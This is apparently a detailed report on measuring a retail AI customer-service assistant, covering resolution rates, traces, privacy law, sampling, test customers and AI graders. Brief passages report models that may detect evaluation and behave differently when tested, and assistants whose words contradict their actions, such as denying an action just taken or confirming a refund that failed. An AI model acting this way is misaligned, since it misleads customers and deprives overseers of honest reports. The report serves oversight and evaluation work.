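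unsolved = 18,000 × 100/400 = 4,500

solved = 26,000 − 4,500 = 21,500, or about 54% of 40,000

A different random sample of 400 would have given a slightly different count, so the true number of unsolved cases probably lies between about 3,700 and 5,300. Even if it was only about 3,700, the assistant solved no more than about 56%.

Most of the follow-up involves comparing records, and a contributor to evidueMaker's thread describes how. Staff export the resolved conversations with each customer's email address and the time of resolution, then export contacts from the phone, email and other chat systems. They put email addresses and phone numbers into consistent formats, match the records by customer, and flag anyone who made contact elsewhere within 72 hours, then repeat the search with a seven-day window. Someone reads a sample of the flagged contacts, because some are about a new problem.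 If the assistant can issue refunds, staff add the payment records and look for confirmed refunds that never went out.

Records won't settle every case. Customers who give up don't make contact again, so employees have to read their conversations and, if necessary, write to them, and some won't reply. If the follow-up finds 100 unsolved cases and leaves another 40 undecided, the estimate should be a range, from 4,500 if all 40 were solved to 6,300 if none were.

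These 4,500 conversations aren't the same as the 800 materially wrong answers. Many will contain a true answer to a question the customer didn't ask, or instructions she couldn't follow. Conversely, a customer who was wrongly told she has 30 days to return a lamp will say her question was answered. Staff therefore need to check the answer against the current policy as well as ask the customer, and do the same for some of the 8,000 confirmed resolutions.

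### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the wider point that a measure becomes less reliable when people are rewarded for changing it.

The retailer's resolution rate may be a fair guide before anyone is rewarded for it, since it will usually rise when the assistant answers better. Then the retailer offers its service manager a bonus for raising the rate. She can correct the returns file so that the assistant solves more problems, or she can remove the button for reaching a person, which is quicker. If 2,000 more customers a month then leave instead of asking for an employee, the reported rate rises from 65% to 70%. The assistant solves no more problems than before, and those customers lose the help an employee would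 have given them.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A team that tests two versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the higher rate will choose the version without the button, and may never ask why its rate was higher.

Vendors are under pressure to raise the resolution rate. In Stripe's interview, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, says "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates", because Intercom succeeds only if its clients do. That reasoning holds as long as the rate tracks solved problems. Deployers feel the pressure too. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) describes the experience of the writer's company, which supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums, where a breakdown leaves visitors queuing. The company's employees stepped in when they saw Fin giving wrong instructions, but Intercom still charged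 for a resolution because the customer hadn't asked for a person. To avoid the fee, the employees would have had to let a stressed customer try the wrong steps first.

According to the same post, Intercom designed the rule to stop deployers from stepping in after correct answers to escape the charge. But the rule also gives deployers a reason to delay help. Intercom announced in May 2025 that an employee's reply would cancel the charge, then withdrew the statement as a mistake. Another deployer in the thread had moved its VIP customers off Fin, then told staff to wait until a customer clicked "talk to a human" before stepping in. It didn't think this affected its bill and seems to have wanted to give Fin time to improve, but its ordinary customers still had to wait.

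### Whether to pay by outcome

The argument for outcome pricing is that a vendor that charges per conversation earns as much from a failure as from a success. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists one plan at $2 per conversation and the Help Agent at $2 per resolution. For the retailer's 40,000 conversations and 26,000 counted resolutions, the first would cost $80,000 and the second $52,000, with no charge for the 14,000 conversations the vendor counts as unresolved. In April 2026, HubSpot replaced its charge of $1.00 per conversation with one of $0.50 per resolved conversation, according to Resolve247's *HubSpot AI Pricing Explained*.

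Opus Research's *Zendesk Relate Getting the Job Done with a Resolution Platform* (2025) argues that outcome-based pricing removes the worry that a vendor will encourage customers to use its AI just to raise fees. Sierra, which sells its AI this way, adds in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that a vendor that charges per employee seat loses revenue when its AI works well, because its clients then need fewer seats. A vendor paid by outcome has a reason to keep improving the assistant after launch. O'Reilly recalls that in early 2023 buyers were reluctant to pay for something that might not work, and that outcome-based pricing moved much of this risk to Intercom.

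The weakness is that the vendor gives up its fee only for the failures it counts. At Fin's price, it would earn about $4,455 a month from the 4,500 false resolutions. It would lose some of that money if the assistant asked every silent customer whether her problem was solved, or if customers could reach a person more easily. A vendor that neglects both may eventually lose clients, but only if they check, and they may themselves save money when customers give up.

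Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math". Raje told Martin that in a dispute Salesforce can supply session counts and full transcripts to prove it applied its rules correctly. Those records would show whether the customer stayed silent for two hours, which the retailer may not dispute, but not whether she got her money. Zendesk promises independent verification of every resolution, according to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*. That is better than billing for silence alone, but the verifying model belongs to Zendesk, so the seller is still judging its own work.

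For a deployer that does its own follow-up, paying by outcome is probably still better than paying per conversation, which charges for both silent and admitted failures. Without follow-up, paying by outcome mostly rewards the vendor for anything that makes customers stop replying. Sierra agrees its criteria with each client in advance, so at least some vendors will negotiate. The retailer could ask for three terms: the charge is cancelled if the customer makes contact again about the same problem within seven days, on any channel; the bill is reduced by the share of false resolutions found in the monthly sample; and the vendor reports results under both the old and new definitions for several months after any change of definition.

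### Pairs, baselines and thresholds

Because every measure can mislead, the retailer should read each one beside another that would move the other way if the improvement were false.

| Measure | Read it beside | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | Share of followed-up assumed resolutions that were really solved | The rate rises and the solved share falls |
| Containment rate | Repeat contact within seven days, and time to reach a person | Fewer handovers, but more customers return or wait longer |
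| Satisfaction score | Correct outcome in a random sample | Ratings hold steady while wrong answers increase |
| Cost per contact | Cost per solved problem | Contacts get cheaper and solutions dearer |
| Refunds the assistant confirmed | Refunds owed and paid, from the payment system and a check of refusals | A confirmation has no matching payment, or staff find refusals that should have been refunds |

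The retailer should also split each pair by language and channel. If one customer in 20 writes in Spanish, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them. That is too few to show a difference, so staff have to draw a separate sample for that group.

A baseline is the value of a measure over a normal period, using a fixed definition. The retailer first writes down which conversations count, which channels the figure covers, and how long a silence or a return period lasts. It then records the measure for, say, eight weeks and notes any sales or courier strikes. It keeps the underlying counts outside the vendor's dashboard so that it can recalculate the old figure after a change like Zendesk's or Ada's. If employees still handle some of the same questions, their results on the same measures make a useful comparison.

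An action threshold is the value at which a named person must do a specified thing by a deadline. Participants in the NIST workshops had no agreed thresholds, so the retailer will have to choose its own, and chance variation limits how tight they can be. In the follow-up sample, 25% of the cases assumed to be resolved were not. Two monthly samples of 400 can easily differ by up to six percentage points by chance, so a threshold of 26% would raise a false alarm in more than one month in three, while 31% would do so in about one month in 40. The retailer should compare each month with the baseline, not with the previous month, because a rise of two points a month would seem small each time but would bring the share to 31% after three months.

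A baseline records how good the service was, which may not have been good enough. A retailer that accepts 25% of problems going unsolved as normal will raise no alarm while 4,500 customers a month leave without a solution. It also needs a target based on what customers lose. Some failures need no baseline. One confirmed refund with no matching payment is reason enough to look for others the same day.

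The retailer should set its thresholds before it sees the figures, so that nobody can choose them to excuse a bad month. Suppose the usual share of repeat contacts about refunds is 12%. If the share passes 15% in any week, a written rule might require the head of customer service to read 50 of those conversations within two working days. If five or more contain a wrong refusal, she would send all refund requests to employees until staff have found and corrected the cause.

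## Recording conversations and choosing which ones people read

When repeat contacts pass the retailer's threshold, the head of customer service has two days to read 50 conversations. If the retailer kept only the messages, she can see what the assistant told each customer but not what it did. She needs the trace, a step-by-step record of the conversation that includes the software's actions between messages.

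### What a trace must hold

Red Hat, a software company, describes a tracing tool that records the user's message, the model's reasoning text, the tools it chose, the exact requests and responses, and how long each step took. To reconstruct an answer weeks later, a reviewer also needs to know which versions were running and what happened to the customer afterwards.

| Trace entry | What a reviewer can find out from it |
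|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions, search software and tools | Whether the answer came before or after a change, and who else received answers from the same versions |
| The full text the model received for each reply | Whether an instruction or an earlier message was missing |
| Passages retrieved, with the name and date of each document | Whether the assistant used the old 30-day returns policy or misread the new one |
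| Tool calls: each request, response, delay and retry | Whether the refund went through |
| Filters that blocked or changed a message | Whether the customer saw what the model wrote |
| Handovers: the reason, the time and the notes passed on | How long the customer waited, and whether she had to explain everything again |
| Later events: payments, returns, repeat contacts, complaints | Whether she got what the assistant promised |

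The second entry is easy to leave out because the transcript seems to cover it. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how teams run such systems, reports that many programs give the model only the latest part of a long conversation and may discard early but important instructions. A reviewer with only the transcript would conclude that the model had ignored something it never received. The model's reasoning text isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, so documents and tool responses are better evidence.

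With a ready-made assistant, the vendor holds many of these entries, so the retailer should ask for an export of full traces before signing the contract.

### A refund that never went out

Suppose the customer with the cracked $60 lamp gets a quick, polite reply confirming her refund. This is the trace:

| Time | Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Customer's request | Cracked lamp, order number, wants her money back |
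| 10:02:12 | Versions | Instructions no. 41, a dated model version, refund tool 3.2 |
| 10:02:13 | Document search | Current returns policy, passage on damaged goods |
| 10:02:14 | Order look-up | One lamp, $60, delivered three days earlier |
| 10:02:17 | Refund request | Amount sent as "$60", though the payment system accepts only "60" |
| 10:02:18 | Response | Normal completion code, but the field for the refund number is blank |
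| 10:02:20 | Assistant's reply | Confirms a $60 refund within five working days |
| Nine days later | Phone call | Customer asks where her money is; an employee finds no refund and issues one |

A reviewer who saw only the transcript would pass this conversation, because the assistant applied the right policy to the right order and stated the correct amount. But the refund failed because the request contained a dollar sign, and the assistant mistook the blank response for a success. Wang and colleagues list malformed requests like this one among the usual causes of failed tool calls, along with delays and calls to the wrong interface.

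The last row comes from the phone system, and somebody has to connect it to the trace. If the customer never calls, the only sign of a problem in the trace is the blank field, which a tired reviewer could easily miss. The retailer therefore still needs to match confirmed refunds with payments.

The opposite failure also happens. In an incident Red Hat describes, a request succeeded but the response timed out, so the agent kept retrying until it had created 43 duplicate tickets. A refund tool that behaved this way could pay a customer many times. The usual protection is to give each refund its own reference number and send it with every attempt so the payment system can ignore repeats. The same deployment told a customer she had 90 days to return a product when the policy allowed 30. She returned it on day 47, and the company had to honour the $280 return. Red Hat sells monitoring software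 and doesn't name the deployment, so these incidents illustrate what can go wrong but don't show how often it does.

### Limits that privacy sets

The lamp customer's trace contains her name, her address and what she bought. Other customers mention an illness or a debt while explaining why they need a refund. A more complete trace exposes more of this personal information, so the retailer has to make a few decisions before it starts recording.

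Customers should learn before their first message that they are talking to software, which company supplies it, that both the retailer and the supplier keep the conversation, and that employees may read it. Software should mask card numbers and passwords before it stores anything, because no reviewer needs them. Names and addresses are harder to handle because staff must be able to match a conversation with a payment and find the customer if a fault is discovered later. The retailer can replace these details with a code and keep the key in a separate file. Automatic redaction will still miss some details in free text, so reviewers need a way to report them.

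Deleting traces early protects customers from leaks but makes it impossible to find those who received a wrong answer. New York's chatbot had been public for about five months when the first article about its errors appeared. A retailer whose errors went unnoticed for that long would lose the earliest cases if it deleted everything after 90 days. One compromise is to delete full traces after 90 days but keep a short record of each decision for two years, with the order number, the amount, the outcome and the versions in use.

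Most reviewers can work with coded traces. Only a few named employees should be able to look up the person behind a code, and the system should log each time they do. The same limits should apply to the vendor's staff.

### Wiretapping suits over AI in customer service

In the United States, customers have sued over this kind of recording under much older laws. One section of California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act forbids intercepting a communication without the consent of everyone taking part. A participant can't eavesdrop on their own conversation, so the suits depend on whether the AI vendor counts as part of the business the customer contacted or as a third party. Another section requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and it applies to the retailer itself.

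In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Eliza Taylor sued over a phone call to a Domino's restaurant in which she gave her name, address and card number. She says she didn't know that an AI assistant from another company, ConverseNow, was taking the order. ConverseNow argued that it was merely Domino's tool. Some judges accept this argument if the vendor only stores and analyses conversations for its client. Others ask whether the vendor could use the conversations for its own purposes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California chose the second test, known as the capability approach, and cited ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described using calls to improve its products. It let the case continue on 11 August 2025. At that stage a court has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that ConverseNow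 broke the law.

Chats can lead to the same claims. The order discusses *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a suit over chat software that went ahead once the plaintiff added details of how Salesforce used the chats to train its AI models. The order also distinguishes several other chat cases in which plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the vendor used the chats for anything except its client's benefit.

The lawsuit over Google's call-centre AI has run for longer. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, reported that a judge let *Ambriz v. Google* proceed in February 2025 because Google's capability to use the calls could be enough to support the claim. Google has since argued that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon told callers about the recording and outside service providers (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in August that Google can't rely on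 its clients' policies for consent (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). If Google's argument succeeds, the wording of a deployer's notice could decide whether its vendor is protected.

Vendors have also won some cases. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, contrast *Valencia v. Invoca*, which a California federal court allowed to proceed in November 2025, with *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which an Illinois federal court dismissed two months later. The Illinois plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The court found that real-time transcription and analysis were essential to the phone service RingCentral sold. A San Francisco court similarly held that the phone company Dialpad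 was immune under the California act, according to *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* (2025), by Dialpad's own lawyers, Keker, Van Nest & Peters. Judging by these two rulings, a phone company with built-in AI seems safer from wiretapping claims than a separate AI vendor connected to someone else's line.

Callers keep filing new lawsuits over outside companies' access to their calls. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that this notice didn't tell her a separate company, SoundHound, would receive the conversation and use it to improve its AI. *Pegasystems class action alleges its AI secretly listened to U.S. Bank calls* (Richards, 2026) reports another proposed class action, in which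 callers to U.S. Bank accuse the software company Pegasystems of listening to and analysing their calls without consent.

Most of these suits target vendors, but deployers can be sued too. Heartland Dental was a defendant alongside RingCentral, and the California statute also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) warns companies that use such software about this liability.

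The retailer can still read its own conversations to check their quality, provided it has given proper notice. Much of the added risk comes from the vendor's reuse of them. Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes (2026), in *AI Transcription Tools*, advise companies to sign contracts that limit vendors to processing data for the company's own purposes and forbid training without explicit consent. They also recommend giving customers a simple way to refuse, and note that California accepts consent implied by adequate notice. A contract that bars reuse should help under the capability approach, though a strict judge could still consider what the vendor's software is able to do.

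### European data protection rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any trace that the retailer can connect with a person. It still applies if the retailer replaces the customer's name with a code but keeps the key that links the two. The retailer needs a legal basis for monitoring, such as a legitimate interest that the customer's interests don't override. It must tell the customer what it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data once it no longer needs them for that purpose. It must also give her a copy if she asks for one. Health details have stricter protection, even when a customer volunteers them.

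A vendor that handles conversations for the retailer needs a contract that limits it to the retailer's instructions. If the vendor uses the conversations for its own purposes, it takes on a controller's full legal duties for that use. Vendor reuse is therefore a problem on both sides of the Atlantic.

Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but the standard for anonymity is high. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out three tests from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The data must contain no combination of details unique to one person, must be impossible to match with information held elsewhere, and must not support a specific conclusion about an individual. A monthly summary that mentions a hospice's order for 40 lamps would probably fail the first test.

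### Summarising conversations without reading them

Reviewers can read only a small share of 40,000 conversations, and each one they read intrudes on a customer's privacy. Some AI companies use software that summarises large numbers of conversations and shows staff only the summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Anthropic built for conversations with its assistant Claude. One model writes a note on the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar notes and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A second model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

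Clio recovered the categories of 19,476 invented conversations with known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no private information appeared in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the retailer's month of conversations would have cost about $20 at that rate.

The retailer could use a tool like this to learn that hundreds of customers have started asking about a recalled lamp. The tool is much worse at measuring how often the assistant is wrong. The 94% figure applies to topics, and Anthropic warns that nobody validated the original tool's judgments of how a model behaved. A model asked to report a problem in every conversation will report one, however small. About 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group, and two runs on the same data produce different groups, so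 the size of a group doesn't show how common a problem is. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't identify a single extreme case or prove that something never happens.

Mistakes in the set-up are also hard to notice. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups run their own questions on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers first tested the questions on public chats they could read. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked on the public chats gave misleading categories on the real conversations, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the text behind the summaries. The retailer can avoid this problem by letting a few authorised reviewers read a sample from each group.

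The privacy protection also has limits. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published summaries, and the team couldn't. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. They assumed the attacker was an outsider who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker could extract the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always right when claiming to have found it. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because outsiders don't know in advance which weeks a study will cover. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know. The retailer faces less of this risk if it keeps the summaries to itself,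 because outsiders wouldn't see them.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's alternative, which has a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Adding or removing any one conversation can only slightly change the probability of any particular result, so the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising every private detail. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) used the method on image requests that the researchers weren't allowed to view. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both *Urania* and *CLIOPATRA*, so the criticism of Clio comes partly from someone with a rival method. Because of the guarantee, a fault that affects only a few customers may not show up in the results.

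A retailer that finds a fault also has to find the people the fault affected. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size and allows a small number of authorised staff to trace results back to accounts. The retailer would need a similar arrangement, also limited to a small number of authorised staff.

### How many conversations to read

To estimate how often the assistant is wrong, the retailer needs a random sample, which a program should draw from the complete list of conversations, including those that ended after one message. Suppose reviewers read 300 random conversations and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A clean sample of this size is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, by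 which the rate could still be about 3/n after n cases without errors. Even at a 1% rate, 400 of the 40,000 conversations each month would contain errors.

Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. A fault in 0.1% of conversations affects 40 customers a month, and the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 400 is only about one in three:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

The retailer would have to read almost 3,000 conversations to raise its chance of finding the fault to 95%. Three monthly samples of 400 would give it about a 70% chance, if the fault lasted all three months.

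The retailer can use the same reading time better by splitting the conversations into groups and sampling each group at random, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose 2,000 conversations a month are high-stakes because they involve a refund of more than $50, an injury or a change to the customer's account. The retailer could read one in ten of those and about one in a hundred of the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
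|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 2,000 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 120 |
| All others | 38,000 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 570 |
| Total | 40,000 | 600 | 18 | | 690 |

weighted error rate = 690 / 40,000 ≈ 1.7%

Dividing 18 errors by 600 conversations would give 3%, which is too high because a third of the conversations read came from a group that makes up 5% of the total. The 1.7% is also uncertain because the larger group had only six errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.4%. The sample does show that high-stakes conversations go wrong far more often than the others. A simple random sample of 600 would have included about 30 high-stakes conversations, with perhaps two errors, which is too few to conclude much from.

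The retailer will also want to read conversations that look suspicious and those behind complaints. They serve different purposes:

| Basis for choosing | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The overall error rate, within a known margin, and whether it has changed much | That no rare fault exists |
| Risk: failed tools, refused refunds, repeated questions | That a particular fault exists, with examples for whoever has to correct it | How common the fault is, or that conversations without warning signs are fine |
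| Complaints | How the assistant harmed customers who noticed and spoke up | Anything about customers who didn't notice, or about the overall rate |

If an employee picks 50 suspicious conversations and finds 20 errors, the retailer can't use that 40% to estimate the error rate in the other 39,950. The high-stakes group in the stratified sample is also chosen for risk, but the retailer knows the group's size and reads a random part of it, so it can calculate an error rate for the whole service. It should keep suspicious conversations and complaints out of that calculation.

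### What the reviewer does

Reviewers need written criteria, or they will apply different standards. For a refund conversation, the criteria could be whether the answer matched the policy in force that day, whether the assistant did what it reported doing, whether it left out anything the customer was entitled to, and whether it should have passed the customer to an employee sooner. Each criterion needs a "cannot tell" option. Without one, reviewers may guess, much as Anthropic's tool finds a fault when it is instructed to find one. Many "cannot tell" answers usually mean something is missing from the trace.

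Reviewers also have to know the subject. A reviewer who didn't know the city's rule on tips would have approved the New York chatbot's answer about tips, because it was clear and confident. A retailer needs reviewers who know its returns policy and the basics of consumer law, and who can refer hard cases to a lawyer.

If checking the facts in a conversation takes ten minutes, reviewing 600 conversations a month takes 100 hours, which is less than one full-time job. If a manager expects reviewers to read 30 conversations an hour, they have two minutes for each. In that time they can judge the assistant's tone but can't look up the payment.

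Two people should read some of the conversations independently, without seeing each other's verdicts, the customer's rating or a score from an AI grader (a language model that checks conversations against written criteria). Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 conversations. Both mark the same four as wrong, each marks three more that the other passed, and they agree that 90 are fine. They agree on 94 out of 100, which sounds excellent. But most conversations are fine, so two people marking 7% of them at random would agree about 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

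kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.54 is mediocre because the reviewers agreed on only four of the ten conversations that at least one of them marked as wrong.

Suppose a senior colleague then checks all ten and confirms that they all contain errors. Each reviewer caught four of the other's seven, or 57%. If one reviewer usually catches that share of errors, the upper limit implied by 300 conversations without a reported error rises from 400 affected customers a month to about 700. It could be higher, because both reviewers tend to miss errors that are hard to recognise. The reviewers should discuss each disagreement, rewrite the criterion that caused it and try again on new conversations.

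It is still unclear how much of this work software can take over. Rao and colleagues' open questions include how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring, and how often to monitor. Whatever the balance, to check whether automatic scores are right, the retailer needs some conversations that people have judged carefully.

### Test customers

Reviewers often have to work out what the right answer would have been. The retailer can avoid this by having employees or contractors pose as customers and ask questions with known answers. Shops have long used mystery shoppers this way, and The Markup's reporters did much the same with New York's chatbot.

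A test customer might order a lamp, report it as cracked and ask for a refund through the public chat. Staff then check the reply and whether the money arrives on the card. One try isn't enough, since an assistant that gets a question wrong one time in ten has a 59% chance of answering it correctly five times in a row. It takes 29 tries, each worded differently, to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Software can send most of the questions, while people handle the orders and payments.

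Test customers are especially useful for finding unequal treatment. The retailer can send the same complaint 100 times in English and 100 times in Spanish. If the assistant approves 95 of the English requests and 85 of the Spanish ones, the difference is probably not due to chance. Real conversations seldom allow such a clean comparison because the customers and their problems also differ.

The tests have to look real. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when tested. Test accounts should have ordinary names and order histories, and whoever maintains the assistant shouldn't know which accounts are tests. The questions also need to change regularly. Otherwise someone will eventually add the correct answers to the assistant's instructions, and it will pass the test without getting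 better at anything else. The retailer should leave these conversations out of its resolution rate and other figures.

Test customers can ask only what somebody thought of asking, and their results don't show how many real customers have the same problem. When a reviewer finds a new kind of error in a random sample, the retailer can write a test question for it and ask that question every week. Conversations with test customers contain no real customer's details, so the retailer can keep their traces indefinitely and share them with its vendor.

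## Scoring every conversation automatically and detecting change

Random samples and test customers leave most real conversations unread. Reading all 40,000 conversations each month, at ten minutes each, would take about 6,700 hours, the work of roughly 40 full-time employees. An AI grader can score all of them within hours. But the grader also makes errors, and the retailer has to measure them before using the scores to estimate how often the assistant is wrong or whether it is getting worse.

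### What the grader receives and returns

The retailer gives the grader written criteria, the evidence to judge and a fixed format for its answer. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer service agents in regulized industries, gives its grader the task, a checklist and a record of what the agent did. For each rule, the grader returns a pass or fail, a severity, the place in the record that supports the verdict, and the evidence. A conversation fails if it fails any rule, however minor.

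For the $60 lamp refund that never went out, the completed form might look like this:

| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The decision matches the returns policy in force that day | Pass | Passage on damaged goods; lamp delivered three days earlier |
| The assistant did what it told the customer | Fail, critical | The refund response has no refund number, but the reply confirms a refund |
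| The reply includes everything the customer was entitled to | Pass | Full refund offered |
| An employee took over if the rules required it | Pass | $60 is below the $100 limit |

The evidence column lets a reviewer check a verdict quickly, but reviewers should also check which rule the grader applied. In an insurance call from *CompliBench* (2026), a grader correctly found no violation but matched a polite goodbye to the rule on transferring callers instead of the rule on ending calls. If a retailer counts failures by rule, a similar error could lead it to rewrite the wrong instruction.

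A grader that received only the transcript would pass the lamp conversation. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how often an assistant's words contradict its actions. Four mid-sized models acted as a bank's assistant in 3,120 simulated conversations, and a program scored each conversation by the assistant's actions. In 26% of the violations, the assistant denied taking an action it had just taken, so anyone reading the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis in which two language models compared messages with actions and a person checked their work.

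Checking only the final result isn't enough either. Huyut cites a finding from *CXBench* that 80% of the runs with the right outcome had broken the required process. For the retailer, an example would be the assistant paying a correct refund without looking up the order.

The grader also needs the current policy. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes instructions for a grader that receives the agent's policy, its tools, the conversation and a program's list of tool calls. The grader must flag any action the agent claimed without a successful tool call, and must judge the agent only on information it had. This is fair to the agent, but it would pass an assistant that promised 30 days for returns because its file was out of date. The retailer should therefore check both whether the answer followed the documents the assistant received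 and whether it matches today's policy. An answer that followed the documents but doesn't match the policy points to an outdated file rather than a fault in the model.

Some criteria don't need a language model. A short program can match confirmed refunds with payments or correctly count the days since delivery. In one of Huyut's set-ups, a second copy of the same model reviewed every action before it took effect. This cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4%, but the share of correct cases stayed at 66.7% for the bank's 14-day limit on withdrawing from a loan. The reviewing copy probably made the same date errors as the assistant. The retailer's returns period is also 14 days. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers who inspect traces to find a fault rarely turn what they checked into an automatic test.

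### How well graders match people

Published results differ so much that the retailer can't use an accuracy figure from another company's service. *PROBE* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts on policy compliance with the agreed verdict of human reviewers in 207 cases. The reviewers found violations in 20% of the cases and the grader in 77%. The grader missed only four of the 42 real violations but raised 121 false alarms.

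Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found the opposite problem in an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Reviewers read generated test conversations in full. In one batch, the automatic check had caught two of the nine recurring faults they identified, and in a batch of 100 conversations it had caught none of 23 defects. Yet the grader had written a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. Its form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart under brand voice. The check that could block a release relied on crashes and a few fixed rules, and never used the grader's scores.

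The retailer could repeat both mistakes even with an excellent grader. It also needs a category for each kind of failure it cares about and a rule for what happens after a failing score. Zhang and colleagues also found that faults were harder to catch when the evidence was spread over several messages. In one of their scenarios, a customer fills a cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms the order. Each reply could look fine on its own. The researchers suggest giving the grader the cart's contents before and after each step, though they haven't tested how much this would help.

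A grader can also be close to human judgement on one criterion and far off on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), who work for the software company Sprinklr, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 retail and telecom conversations. Three people also scored the conversations, taking 24 to 36 minutes per case. People and graders gave similar scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns. Human scores in telecom for the safety of irreversible actions were four to six times as high as the graders'. The graders' scores for reaching the customer's goal after a speech-recognition error were roughly four to nine times as high as the human ones. The researchers compared averages over many conversations, so even the similar scores don't prove that graders and people agreed case by case.

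People, too, disagree about matters of taste. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human annotators and graders judged which of two service dialogues would satisfy the user more. Graders agreed with annotators in 59% of ratings, and annotators agreed with each other in 47%. Much of the gap came from ties, which annotators declared far more often than graders. A retailer can have its grader score whether a reply was "helpful", but its own staff wouldn't agree on the right score.

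Narrow yes-or-no questions work better. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor, human annotators and a grader checked 522 case summaries on three points, including whether the summary was true to the conversation. The grader agreed with the auditor more than the annotators did on almost every measure, and worked about 15 times as fast. This is a good reason to break a broad criterion into small factual ones, although checking a summary against a text is easier than checking a refund against a policy and a payment record.

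Graders can also react to details that shouldn't affect the score. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts, changing the employee's name, style or background details while keeping the substance the same. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of verdicts flipped. Information about the employee's past performance had the largest effect, up to 16.4%. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little.

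The same weakness could affect how a grader treats conversations with different customers, even though those graders assessed human employees and the retailer's assistant has no gender or career. If the grader misses more errors in Spanish than in English, the service to Spanish speakers will look better than it is. The retailer can test for this by changing the customer's name or translating a conversation, then grading it again. The retailer should also leave earlier scores out of the evidence it gives the grader.

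### From flagged conversations to an error rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations it passes. Suppose the retailer's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, and the assistant is materially wrong in 2% of conversations.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materially wrong | 640 | 160 | 800 |
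| Acceptable | 1,568 | 37,632 | 39,200 |
| Total | 2,208 | 37,792 | 40,000 |

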